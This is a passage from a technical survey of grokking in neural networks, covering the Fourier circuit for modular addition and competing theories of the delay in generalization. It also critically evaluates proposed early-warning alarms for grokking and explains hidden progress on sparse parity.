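$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cos\left(w_k(a+b-c) + \varphi_k + \psi_k - \chi_k\right)$$

plus other terms. If $\chi_k = \varphi_k + \psi_k$, the phases cancel, and this term peaks at the right answer in every unit. The other terms keep random phases, so they mostly cancel when the network has many units. The wider the network, the more accurate the solution.

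Trained networks come close to these weights. Gromov found periodic weights after training with plain gradient descent and with AdamW, an optimizer that adapts its step size to each weight. In both cases the combination $\varphi_k + \psi_k - \chi_k$ clustered around zero. The trained networks reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than the formula needs with random phases, because training can adjust the phases so that the unwanted terms cancel better. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) found similar agreement for sums of four numbers modulo 11.

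This settles what a successful network of this type computes, but not when training will produce one, because the formula describes only the finished weights. Gromov left open both the training dynamics and the smallest share of the table from which a network can generalize. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) has since presented a theory of the dynamics, which covers how units come to use single frequencies and how their phases line up during training.

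### How much the reference case varies

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes a second algorithm that some networks learn, which averages the points for $a$ and $b$ instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint's direction still encodes $a+b$, but its distance from the centre is $|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|$, so the strength of the signal depends on $a-b$, unlike in the first algorithm. Restricted loss keeps only waves in $a+b$, so it would capture only part of this solution.

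In the experiments of Nanda and colleagues, every network that was trained with weight decay and generalized used some version of the first algorithm. But in one network trained on 80% of the table, the sum of cosines explained only 64% of the variance in the scores, even though held-out accuracy was above 99.95%. Networks trained with dropout (random deletion of units during training) instead of weight decay also grokked, but their embeddings were not concentrated on a few frequencies. Anyone who uses the task as a testbed should check the circuit in each new configuration before relying on these measures.

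The timing of the transition varies much more than the algorithm the network learns. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, swept weight decay in a four-layer transformer. With weight decay below about 0.016, the network rarely grokked within the training budget. At 10, it failed differently, with all its attention heads producing identical patterns. The lower boundary was about 0.051 for a plain feed-forward network and 0.037 for an LSTM, an older type of sequence model. All these boundaries depend on the training budget.

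The next table compares a few changes. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the right answer. Squared error penalizes the distance between each score and a fixed target. The target is higher for the right answer than for the others.

| Source | Network | Change | Date of generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma | four-layer transformer, cross-entropy | weight decay 0.1 → 2.0 | epoch 1,090 → 83 |
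| Mehendale and Chopra | one hidden layer, squared error | weight decay 0 → 0.1 | step 12,700 → 13,400 |
| Mehendale and Chopra | one hidden layer, cross-entropy | learning rate 0.003 → 0.01 | step 27,500 → 10,100 |
| Nanda and colleagues | one-layer transformer, cross-entropy | training share 30% → 60% | epoch 10,000 → no delay |

The choice of loss can affect grokking more than any other setting. Within 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, Mehendale and Chopra's network grokked in every run with squared error but in only one of five with cross-entropy. The modulus also matters. Nanda and colleagues got grokking modulo 53 only after raising weight decay from 1 to 5, whereas modulo 401 the network generalized immediately.

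The circuit for modular addition is well understood, but the training step at which the transition happens depends on the training settings. This is useful for testing detectors, because an experimenter can move the transition by a factor of ten and check whether the detections move with it. A good result at one setting is weak evidence about how a detector will do at others.

### Competing circuits and shrinking weights

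Most explanations of the delay start from the observation that a network can fit its training pairs either by memorizing them or by computing the answers. The network memorizes quickly, but each additional pair takes more weight to store. It learns the Fourier circuit more slowly, but the circuit needs the same amount of weight however large the addition table is. Because weight decay penalizes large weights, it gradually shifts the network toward the circuit once both solutions exist.

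Varma and colleagues (2023) developed this into a theory of circuit efficiency. According to Barez and colleagues, the theory correctly predicted two new effects. In "ungrokking", a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing when it is trained further on too little data. In "semi-grokking", delayed generalization reaches only partial accuracy. These effects are good tests of the theory because nobody had designed it to fit them. They support the claim that the two solutions compete, but they don't predict how many steps a particular run will take.

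*Omnigrok* (2022) explains the delay mainly through the weight norm, the overall size of the weights. It argues that training loss can be low at any sufficiently large norm, while held-out loss is low only in a narrower range. On this account, a network can memorize the training data at a large norm and generalize only after weight decay shrinks the norm into that range.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turned this waiting time into a formula. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction $\eta\lambda$, and the delay is, up to a constant factor,

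$$\frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\log\frac{\|\theta_{\text{mem}}\|^2}{\|\theta_{\text{gen}}\|^2},$$

where the two norms are those of the memorizing and the generalizing weights. At a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1, the ratios they measured, 7.5 to 28.5, give about 2,000 to 3,400 steps. Forecasts made at the moment of memorization missed the actual delay by 35% on average.

The formula does not easily explain differences between seeds. Mehendale and Chopra's transformers all had the same learning rate and weight decay, yet their transition dates differed by a factor of three. Either the logarithm of the norm ratio tripled, which means the ratio in the latest run was the cube of the ratio in the earliest, or the weights shrank at quite different rates under identical settings.

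### Whether the norm is the cause

The weight norm falls before the network generalizes. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested whether that fall is necessary. In ordinary runs, a network with one hidden layer generalized at nearly the same norm each time. They then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value. The network generalized at every norm they tried near that value, including higher ones, but holding the norm 10% higher roughly doubled the time it took. A single rescaling had little effect because the optimizer soon restored the norm. The norm therefore controls the speed of the transition in these networks, but they don't have to reach a particular norm first.

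Rescaling the weights also rescales the output scores, and a follow-up by Truong (2026), *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, separated the two effects. With cross-entropy, large scores push the probabilities of memorized answers so close to 1 that almost no gradient remains. Truong held the norm fixed and divided the scores by a constant before computing the loss. For addition modulo 59, raising the norm by 15% had delayed generalization from step 3,675 to step 12,600. Returning the scores to their original size while keeping the higher norm removed 83% of that delay, which puts generalization at about step 5,200.

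With squared error, the same rise in the norm caused a proportionally smaller delay, about half as large, and the size of the scores did not explain it. This could partly explain why weight decay matters so much for transformers trained with cross-entropy and so little for Mehendale and Chopra's squared-error network. Truong doesn't identify how the higher norm causes the delay under squared error.

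Gromov's experiments are the hardest to explain with the norm account. They used plain gradient descent, squared error and no weight decay, and the networks still grokked, with weight norms that grew as generalization began. The delay law includes a proof that any delay requires a higher norm at memorization, but the proof covers only training with regularization such as weight decay, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. Gromov's experiments do show that shrinking weights cannot explain every case. They are also hard to reconcile with *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), which treats weight decay as a threshold for Fourier structure to form in two-layer networks.

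A related idea is that a tendency towards simpler weight matrices causes the transition. If so, forcing the matrices to be simple from the start should make it happen earlier. When Mehendale and Chopra limited the rank of the transformer's embedding, 15 of 20 runs failed to grok. Limiting the rank of another matrix never made the transition earlier on average.

### Noise and barriers

Physicists have proposed that a barrier keeps the network stuck during the delay, much as very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) applied this idea to Gromov's version of the task. Others have disputed whether the barrier it proposes exists.

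Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a different barrier, which is a ridge in the loss itself. Training on small random batches makes the gradient noisy, and now and then the noise pushes the network over the ridge. If $B$ is the batch size and $\Delta E$ the height of the barrier, the typical waiting time $\tau$ satisfies

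$$\log\tau = \text{constant} + \Delta E \cdot \frac{B}{\eta},$$

up to a constant that sets the scale of the noise. They confirmed that $\log\tau$ rises in a straight line as the learning rate falls, in a small network without nonlinearities. Starting from weights that they had deliberately trapped, training took about 5,500 epochs to escape. From random weights it took about 10.

This is good evidence that noise can cause long, abrupt delays, but weak evidence about modular addition. Nanda and colleagues, Gromov, and Mehendale and Chopra trained their networks on the entire training set at every step, so there was no batch noise. On this account, those networks should never have escaped.

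The explanations also differ in how the learning rate should affect the delay. The delay law predicts that a tenfold increase in the learning rate cuts the delay to about a tenth, while escape over a barrier predicts an exponential change. In the one-hidden-layer networks of Truong and colleagues, a tenfold range of learning rates changed the time to generalization about sevenfold, which is much closer to the delay law. Those runs used the full training set for each update, so they can't rule out a role for noise in networks trained on small batches.

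A detector that responds to falling weight norms could work well on Nanda and colleagues' transformers but miss every transition in Gromov's networks, where the norms grow. Testing it on both would reveal this failure.

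## How alarms for grokking perform on modular arithmetic

Networks that learn modular arithmetic take little compute to train and grok at widely varying steps, which makes them convenient for testing alarms meant to go off before held-out accuracy rises. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) lists several such alarms proposed in 2026 alone. Most go off early, but some also go off in networks that never grok, and sometimes an alarm's lead time is due mostly to its rule rather than to the network.

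### Leads created by the baseline window

Most alarms compare a measurement with a baseline of its own earlier values. Mehendale and Chopra tested several alarms that use no held-out examples. Their baseline is the first $W$ steps of the run, and the alarm goes off when the measurement rises more than three standard deviations above the baseline mean.

One of the measurements was Fourier concentration, which shows how close each hidden unit is to reading its input as a single wave. For each unit, they took the Fourier transform of its input weights, scaled the power $p_f$ at each frequency so that the powers add up to 1, and computed

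$$\sum_f p_f^2.$$

A unit tuned to one wave scores 1/2. A real-valued wave splits its power equally between a frequency and its negative, and $(1/2)^2 + (1/2)^2 = 1/2$. Unstructured weights score about 0.02 to 0.03. The learned algorithm uses waves, so a rise in this score looks like a plausible early sign of it.

The table gives their results for this measurement and two others. For the transformer, "early" counts only seeds that grokked after the baseline window ended, since no alarm can go off before then.

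| Network | Measurement | Window $W$ | Early alarms | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | Fourier concentration | 2,500 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 10,000 |
| | | 5,000 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 7,500 |
| | | 10,000 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 2,500 |
| One hidden layer | Size of the gradient | 2,500 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 9,000 |
| | | 5,000 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 2,500 |
| | | 10,000 | 3 of 15 | 3 of 5 | 0 |
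| Transformer | Fourier concentration | 2,500 | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 7,625 |
| | | 5,000 | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 5,250 |
| | | 10,000 | 9 of 9 | 7 of 7 | 1,000 |
| Transformer | Singular-value concentration | 2,500 | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 3,125 |
| | | 5,000 | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 1,625 |
| | | 10,000 | 9 of 9 | 3 of 7 | 750 |

In each of the first three rows, the window and the lead add up to 12,500, which is about the step at which these networks grokked. Whichever window Mehendale and Chopra chose, the alarm went off at the first measurement after it in at least 14 of the 15 runs. The lead of 10,000 steps is therefore just the grokking step minus the 2,500-step window.

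Any steadily drifting measurement can produce this result. Suppose a measurement rises by the same amount at every step, in every network, and has nothing to do with grokking. Over the first $W$ steps, its mean is the value it had at step $0.5W$, and its standard deviation is the amount it rises in $W/\sqrt{12}$, or about $0.29W$, steps. Three standard deviations above the mean is then the value it reaches at step

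$$0.5W + 3 \times 0.289W \approx 1.37W.$$

With a window of 2,500 steps, the alarm goes off at about step 3,400. If the network groks at step 12,500, the alarm comes about 9,100 steps early. With a window of 5,000 steps, this lead drops to about 5,700. If the drift speeds up over time, the alarm goes off sooner after the window ends.

A baseline taken at a single step can have the same effect. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, trained eight transformers on multiplication modulo 97 and compared three alarms, each using its measurement's value at step 3,000 as the baseline. One alarm goes off when the size of a running average of the gradient falls below half its baseline. In three runs it went off at step 3,100, the first check after the baseline, which was 1,900 to 2,300 steps before grokking. In the other five it went off 300 to 6,500 steps after grokking. On those first three runs alone, this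 alarm would have looked better than the one Golwala proposed.

A late baseline can also keep an alarm from firing before the network groks. Golwala's own alarm had no lead when the network trained on 50% of the table, and it came 500 steps late when the network trained on 40%. These two networks grokked at steps 3,100 and 3,000, so no alarm with a baseline at step 3,000 could have given warning. Golwala instead attributes the missing lead at 50% to the network's representations reorganizing and generalizing at nearly the same time.

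### Networks that never grok

The best evidence against Fourier concentration as an alarm comes from five networks that Mehendale and Chopra trained on shuffled answers. These networks had no rule to learn and could not have grokked however long they trained, but the alarm went off in all five. This is partly because the threshold is three standard deviations above the baseline, which can be a tiny rise when the baseline varies little. The alarm can therefore go off while the score is still far below 1/2.

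The transformer's seven negative runs are less clear-cut. They trained on the real task but did not grok within 25,000 steps, six of them because of weaker weight decay. Held-out accuracy in the three runs with weight decay 0.3 had slowly risen to between 9% and 13%, so they might have grokked later. In Howe's terms they are probably budget-censored, and some of the alarms may have been very early instead of false. Even so, the alarm is unreliable, because it also went off in the runs with shuffled answers.

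The size of the gradient did much better with a 5,000-step window. All 15 alarms were early and none were false. However, Mehendale and Chopra tried 63 combinations of measurement, window and threshold on this network, and this was the only one with a perfect record. Suppose an alarm always goes off early in runs that grok, but also goes off in half of all negative runs. It would stay silent in all five negative runs one time in 32. Out of 63 independent alarms of this type, about two would look perfect. The real combinations are not independent, but the result is still weak evidence, and Mehendale and Chopra call it exploratory.

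The same measurement failed with both a shorter and a longer window, which is another reason for caution. The networks trained on shuffled answers also never finished memorizing, ending at about 84% training accuracy. This, rather than the absence of grokking, may be why their gradients behaved differently. Howe tried an alarm for grokking that used no labels, and it failed its confirmation test.

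### An alarm based on unpredictable outputs

Wang, Ying and Kanamori tested a more elaborate alarm in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*. They trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97. Every two steps, they recorded the log-probability of the right answer on 100 fixed training examples and summarized the 100 values with 19 quantiles. They then cut the run into windows of 500 steps and fitted a linear rule to each window that predicts the next state from the current one. A state $\xi_t$ consists of several successive records joined together. Running the rule forward from the first state in the window gives predictions $\hat\xi_t$, and the alarm uses the relative error

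$$\text{residual} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_t \|\xi_t - \hat\xi_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|\xi_t\|^2}}.$$

For example, if a single log-probability goes from −8 to −4 to −2 to −1, halving it at each step predicts the whole sequence, so the residual is 0. If it goes from −8 to −8 to −8 to −1, the best-fitting rule multiplies by 0.71 each time and predicts −8, −5.7, −4.0, −2.8, which gives a residual of about 0.36. The residual is small when the outputs change steadily and large when they change in a way that one linear rule can't describe.

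The alarm goes off when the residual exceeds ten times the run's baseline in two consecutive windows. On four fresh seeds, trained at several weight-decay settings, it had an AUROC of 0.93, a true-positive rate of 0.80 (four of five runs) and a false-positive rate of 0.50 (six of 12). The median lead was 1,068 steps for the four true positives, and 574 steps when the fifth run, where the alarm came late, is included.

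Lowering the threshold lengthened the lead but raised more false alarms, so a lead is hard to interpret without its false-alarm rate. A rule requiring one window at five times the baseline caught all five runs, with a median lead of 1,774 steps, but it also went off in 11 of the 12 negative runs. Raising the threshold to 20 times the baseline, still for a single window, reduced the false alarms to three, but the rule then caught only two of the five runs.

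These numbers are also very uncertain. The 95% interval for the true-positive rate runs from 28% to over 99%, and the interval for the median lead runs from 142 to 2,426 steps. On a second group of seeds, with five runs that grokked and 11 that did not, the same rule raised no alarms. Across both groups, it detected four of ten transitions and raised false alarms in six of 23 negative runs. The study reports this failure as sensitivity to the choice of seeds, which makes the threshold too unreliable to use on a new run.

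The alarm's performance also depended on which of the network's outputs it used. In a smaller set of four runs that grokked, the alarm went off in all four when it used log-probabilities, but in only two before grokking. With the network's raw scores it never went off before grokking, and with its hidden activations it never went off at all. Wang and colleagues think it failed on the activations because the method was designed for single numbers, not because the activations lack information.

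### When the training settings give away the answer

In these experiments, the runs that grokked also differed from the others in weight decay. Transformers with a weight decay of 1 generally grokked within the 6,000-step budget, while those with little or none generally did not. Some runs without weight decay would have needed more than 500,000 steps to grok.

This makes it easy to separate the two groups without detecting a transition. On a pool of 22 runs, ranking by largest total weight norm gave an AUROC of 0.98, while ranking by largest residual gave 0.41, worse than chance. (The 0.93 comes from a different score on a different pool.) The norm may simply reflect the weight-decay setting, which the experimenters chose before training. When used as an alarm, with a threshold chosen to allow 50% false alarms on one group of seeds, the norm never went off on the next group. The residual,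 with its threshold chosen the same way, caught three of four runs with a median lead of about 270 steps.

An early attempt to predict grokking has the same weakness. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) reported that the training loss oscillates in networks that later grok. They trained transformers with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and measured the energy of these oscillations over the first 400 steps. A map of this energy across the settings resembled a map of held-out accuracy after 10,000 steps.

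This would be useful for abandoning unpromising settings early, which was their aim. It does not predict when a network will grok, and the resemblance between two maps does not provide a threshold or a false-alarm rate. Large learning rates also increased the oscillations without producing grokking. The comparison is between settings, so it does not show whether the oscillations would distinguish two seeds trained with the same settings, which an alarm would have to do.

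Notsawo and colleagues also needed a way to decide that a run had failed. They fitted the usual generalization step as a function of the share $r$ of the table used for training,

$$t(r) = a r^{-\gamma} + b,$$

and gave up on a run 1,000 steps after the predicted step. This saves a lot of computation, but it can mislabel slow runs. Mehendale and Chopra's transformers grokked over a threefold range of steps with identical settings, so a cutoff 1,000 steps after the typical date would have counted many of the later ones as failures.

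### Alarms with no false-alarm rate

Golwala's proposed alarm uses the network's representations just before the output layer. It groups held-out examples by their right answer, finds the centre of each group, and computes

$$\text{ILDR} = \frac{\text{mean squared distance between centres}}{\text{mean squared distance of examples from their own centre}}.$$

The ratio rises when the groups tighten or move apart. If the numerator stays at 4 while the denominator falls from 4 to 1, the ratio rises from 1 to 4. The alarm goes off when the ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000, a threshold that Golwala fixed in advance using a separate seed.

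In all eight multiplication runs, the alarm went off before grokking, by 500 to 1,300 steps and 950 on average. This is the most consistent result in these trials. But all eight networks grokked, so the false-alarm rate can't be measured from these runs. Two networks in a later experiment failed to grok, but Golwala had cut their learning rate to a tenth when the alarm went off, so they can't be used to measure it either. An alarm that went off at step 3,500 in every network, whether or not it would grok, would also have been early in all eight runs, with a longer average lead.

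The alarm also needs the answers to held-out examples, and anyone who has those can watch held-out accuracy directly. In five further runs, Golwala measured accuracy 200 steps after the alarm. It was 7% in one run, between 32% and 37% in three, and 99% in the last. Guessing would give about 1%. An alarm set to go off at 5% accuracy might have given a similar warning in most of these runs, with almost no extra computation. Golwala compares ILDR with the weight norm and the gradient average, but not with a low accuracy threshold.

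Golwala's longest lead came from a single network that learned to compose permutations of five objects. The ILDR alarm went off at step 5,400, which was 14,800 steps before the network grokked at step 20,200. The other two alarms also went off more than 12,000 steps before grokking. One of them, which goes off when the weight norm falls 25% below its baseline, had gone off after grokking in all eight multiplication runs. With Golwala's settings, weight decay alone can shrink weights by 25% in under 300 steps if the gradient doesn't oppose it, so a fall of that size can happen without a transition. Testing whether the ILDR alarm was any more specific to grokking would require a network that never groks.

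Golwala also changed the training settings when the alarm went off. Raising the learning rate or weight decay brought grokking forward by several hundred steps on average, while cutting weight decay to a tenth delayed it from about step 5,600 to step 16,300. Golwala takes this as a sign that ILDR tracks a condition for generalization. But weight decay affects the timing of grokking anyway, and Golwala did not test the same changes at other steps. Wang and colleagues ran that control with their own alarm. Halving the learning rate when the alarm went off gave no reliable speedup over halving it at a fixed or random step, and it stopped one run in ten from grokking.

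Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar (2026), in *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential*, propose another geometric signal. It measures how well a set of points covers a location $z$. Two points at distance $d$ have similarity $e^{-td}$, where $t$ sets the scale. Each point $x$ in the set $X$ gets a weight $w(x)$, chosen so that the weighted similarities add up to exactly 1 at every point in the set. The potential at any other location is then

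$$\rho(z, X) = \sum_{x \in X} e^{-t\,d(x,z)}\,w(x),$$

which is close to 1 near the set and close to 0 far away. The signal is the ratio of two potentials at an example's output scores, one from the training examples with the same answer and one from the whole training set. For a training example, both potentials leave out the example itself.

Torkamani and colleagues tested the ratio on a small feed-forward network that learned addition modulo 37 and on a transformer that learned it modulo 113. The ratio's average over the training examples began to rise before held-out accuracy did. They mark the rise on plots but give no rule for raising an alarm, no count of the steps between the two rises, and no runs that failed to grok, so nobody can score the signal as an alarm yet. They chose the scale $t$ mainly by trial and error, and the main plots use $t = 10$ for the first network and $t = 0.01$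 for the second. Someone monitoring a new network would have to choose $t$ before knowing where the rise would be.

In Torkamani and colleagues' feed-forward network, the weight norm gave a slightly earlier signal than the ratio, although Golwala found that the norm lags behind grokking. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the timing of a signal depends on the rule used to detect it. Torkamani and colleagues date the start of the norm's decline, while Golwala waits for a 25% fall. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports early peaks in another measurement on tasks outside arithmetic, but these also need a fixed rule and negative runs before their lead times mean much.

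### Two transitions in one network

The trials so far tested whether an alarm can find one transition, but an informal experiment posted on an online forum tested whether the local learning coefficient (LLC) could separate two. A one-layer transformer learned addition and multiplication modulo 113 together, with a marker in the input indicating which operation to use. The share of addition problems varied from 30% to 70% between runs, while the total number of training problems stayed the same.

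The two operations had separate held-out loss curves, and the network grokked the more common one sooner. The LLC rose as the network memorized its training data, then fell once over the whole period in which the network learned to generalize on both operations. The experimenter had expected a separate stage in the LLC for each operation. The fall began earlier when the mixture was more uneven, so the LLC responded to the change in timing.

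Noise may explain part of this failure. The training loss had large spikes that the experimenter could not remove, and the LLC estimates were sensitive to the sampling settings. But the rule that Hoogland and colleagues use, which places boundaries at plateaus, could have missed the second stage even with perfect estimates. Suppose that learning each operation lowers the LLC steadily over 4,000 steps, that the two contributions add, and that the second fall starts 1,000 steps after the first. The total then falls without a pause for 5,000 steps, so the rule would place no boundary between the two transitions. It could separate them only if the first fall finished, or nearly finished, before the second began. An experimenter could arrange that by adding the multiplication problems only after the network had grokked addition.

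## Sparse parity: learning that the loss does not show

A network's training loss falls as it memorizes part of an addition table. On sparse parity, however, a network that gets fresh examples at every step can train for thousands of steps with no visible improvement in loss or accuracy, and then solve the task quite suddenly. Its weights move towards the solution the whole time, so the task tests whether a detector can find progress that the loss doesn't show.

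### The task

Each input is a list of $n$ signs, +1 or −1, drawn independently with equal probability. The label is the product of $k$ of them:

$$y = \prod_{i \in S} x_i.$$

The subset $S$ of relevant signs stays fixed, and the network has to learn it from examples. For $n = 50$ and $k = 3$, there are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 candidate subsets.

Twenty examples usually contain enough information to identify the right candidate. Each wrong candidate matches a given label half the time, so the average number of wrong candidates that match all 20 is only about 0.02.

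The hard part is finding the relevant subset, because every other subset, even a nearly correct one, predicts the label no better than chance. Suppose the relevant signs are $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and a learner has found $x_1$ and $x_2$. Whatever values these two have, $x_3$ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and so is the label. The guess $x_1x_2$ therefore agrees with the label exactly half the time. So does any single relevant sign, and so does $x_1x_2x_4$, which has two relevant signs and one irrelevant one.

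### A small bias in the gradient

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, explained how gradient descent can find the subset anyway. Their simplest example is a single ReLU unit, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. All its weights start at 1, and the loss is $-y$ times the output. The average push on weight $i$ is then

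$$g_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\,y\,x_i \cdot \mathbf{1}(x_1 + \dots + x_n > 0)\right],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the sum is positive and 0 if not.

If $x_i$ is relevant, it appears twice in $y\,x_i$ and cancels because $x_i^2 = 1$, leaving a product of $k-1$ signs. If $x_i$ is irrelevant, $y\,x_i$ is a product of $k+1$ signs. For even $k$, the shorter product correlates more strongly with the sign of the sum, by a factor of $(n-k)/(k-1)$. With $n = 51$ and $k = 4$, the size of the push is about 0.00115 on a relevant weight and 0.00007 on an irrelevant one. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap.

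With a batch of 32 examples, noise typically changes the push on each weight by about 0.125, more than 100 times the larger of these two numbers. But the noise partly cancels over many steps, while the bias adds up. If the average push stayed constant, the accumulated bias on a relevant weight would equal the accumulated noise after about 12,000 steps.

In practice the push changes as the weights move. For a single sine-shaped unit, the gap grew during training, although the theory doesn't explain why. The loss began to fall only once the relevant weights were larger than all the irrelevant ones.

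### Steady growth behind flat accuracy

Barak and colleagues also analyzed a simplified network in which one can calculate the growth exactly. It divides the inputs into $k$ equal blocks, each containing one relevant sign, takes a weighted sum of each block, and multiplies the sums. Averaged over all inputs, the gradient is zero for every irrelevant weight. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. If all weights start at 1, the relevant ones share a common value $v$, which satisfies

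$$\frac{dv}{dt} = v^{k-1}, \qquad \text{so for } k = 3, \quad v = \frac{1}{1-t}.$$

The next table works this out for three blocks of 100 signs. Training ends at $t = 1$, where $v$ becomes infinite.

| Time $t$ | Relevant weight $v$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.2% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 94% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100% |

The relevant weights grow from the start, but each block's sum also includes 99 irrelevant signs, whose total is typically about 10 in size. Until $v$ is comparable to that, each block's sum is only slightly informative, and the product of the three sums is almost uninformative. Accuracy stays below 51% for the first 71% of the time, or the first 97% with blocks of 10,000 signs. Barak and colleagues proved that for any $k$ of at least 3, this share approaches 100% as the blocks get larger.

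### The theorem and the experiments

Their main theorem covers a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. It requires an even $k$, an odd $n$ that is large compared with $k^4$, initial weights of random sign, and a particular schedule of learning rates. The width must be of order $2^k k$ and the batch size of order $n^k$, up to logarithmic factors. For fixed $k$ and any fixed target loss above zero, the network then reaches that loss in a number of steps at most proportional to $n$, again up to logarithmic factors.

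With batches that large, a single step is enough to distinguish the relevant signs from the rest. The theorem therefore proves that the gradient identifies the relevant signs, but it doesn't describe a long plateau with small batches. It also leaves out $k = 3$, the most common choice in experiments. For odd $k$, both products in the argument have an even number of signs, so their correlation with the sign of the sum is exactly zero, and the network needs bias terms to break the symmetry. For the simplified network with blocks, Barak and colleagues did prove a result that holds for every batch size, in which the number of steps is of order $(n/k)^{2k-1}$, up to logarithmic factors.

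The experiments cover many more settings than the theorem. The researchers trained 15 configurations, including ReLU networks with 10 to 1,000 units and single units with wavy activation functions, on problems with up to 30 signs and $k$ from 2 to 4. For every combination of configuration, loss, initialization and batch size from 1 to 1,024, at least one learning rate let the network solve the task in at least 20% of runs. Transformers also learned the task, but less reliably with small batches. On small problems, training time grew roughly as $n^{\alpha k}$, with a small constant $\alpha$ that depended on the architecture. On larger problems it grew faster, at least with a fixed learning rate.

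Three results suggest that the networks did not find the right subset by random search. In a million trials, no run succeeded almost immediately, whereas random search would have produced some that did. Beyond a certain width, extra units made little difference, although random search would have been much faster in very wide networks because each unit could search separately. Repeated runs from the same initial weights also finished at similar times, even when they saw different examples.

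### Two reference dates

The start of hidden progress is harder to date than the fall in the loss, because the gradient is biased from the first step. In the simplified network, $v$ doubles over the first half of training with no distinct change at any step. Placing a stage boundary in the middle of the plateau would require other evidence that the way the network learns changed there.

For this task, a curve showing how far the solution has formed is therefore a better internal reference than a single transition date. Because the experimenter chose $S$, they know which weights are relevant and can plot them against the irrelevant ones at every checkpoint.

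Barak and colleagues also proposed a measure that does not require knowing $S$, the largest distance any weight has moved from its starting value:

$$\rho_t = \max_i |w_{t,i} - w_{0,i}|.$$

The weights' distance from their starting values rises during the plateau, and its curve clearly differs from that of a network trained on noise. But noise also moves weights away from where they started, so an alarm set at a fixed distance could go off in a network with nothing to learn. The shape of the curve is more useful for telling the two apart, because accumulated bias grows in proportion to the number of steps, while accumulated noise grows only with the square root of that number. Barak and colleagues didn't turn this into an alarm rule, so the measure has no lead time or false-alarm rate yet.

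The measure is also less general than it looks. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, tried similar measures on the related task of deciding whether two numbers are both even or both odd. Weight movement levelled off early in training, and restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before the held-out loss did.

### Sparse and dense subnetworks

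On sparse parity, a network trained repeatedly on a fixed set of examples can memorize them first and generalize only later, which is called grokking. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) studied this in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, using a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units and 1,000 training examples. Each example had 40 signs, three of them relevant.

At each checkpoint, Merrill and colleagues deleted the units with the smallest incoming weights for as long as the network's predictions stayed the same. The number of units left fell by orders of magnitude just as held-out accuracy jumped. In five runs, the final subnetworks had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 units. A network needs eight units to give each combination of three signs its own unit, but they found a construction that needs only six. They suspect that the networks use variants of these two constructions, but they did not verify the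 circuit unit by unit.

The units of the final subnetwork were mostly inactive during memorization. Slightly before the jump, their weights began to grow rapidly, while the weights of most other units shrank. Merrill and colleagues interpret this as competition between a dense subnetwork that fits the training data and a sparse one that generalizes. They have good evidence that the sparse subnetwork takes over from the dense one, but weaker evidence that the weight growth causes the jump, because they didn't intervene on that growth.

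Neither measurement works well as an early warning. One can compute the number of active units from training data alone, but it falls at the same time as the held-out loss. The sparse subnetwork grows earlier, but identifying which units to track requires the fully trained network.

The task also doesn't require sparsity. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) used a training rule that spreads the computation over many units, on a version of the task with 20 signs. A score for how widely the computation is spread rose from 0.15 to 0.96, and test accuracy stayed at 100%. These networks generalized without a delay, so the result doesn't rule out that a sparse subnetwork drives the transition in networks that do grok. But a detector based on sparsification could miss parity learning of this type.

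Theoretical models have so far treated the search and the competition separately. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) models a useful feature competing with irrelevant ones, but the useful feature is present from the start. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) addresses the search and gives a lower bound on how many distinct units a network needs at the start. The bound increases with the number of candidate subsets, even though about $k$ units can represent the answer once the subset is known.

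### Other signals during the plateau

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, tested a measure that assumes nothing about parity. They project the network's activations just before the output layer onto randomly chosen directions, and find the smallest number of directions at which a flat boundary has an even chance of separating the classes. This number falls as the classes become easier to separate. On sparse parity, modular addition and permutation composition, between about 5% and 50% of the fall, measured on held-out examples, came before held-out accuracy began to rise. This shows that the activations improve during the plateau, but the paper gives no alarm threshold and does not report this measure for runs that never generalize.

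Lin and Wang instead raised or lowered weight decay for 500 epochs at some point in the plateau, restored it, and measured how much earlier or later the network generalized. Early in the plateau, the shifts showed no consistent pattern. Later in the plateau, while held-out accuracy was still at chance, raising weight decay consistently brought generalization forward and lowering it delayed generalization.

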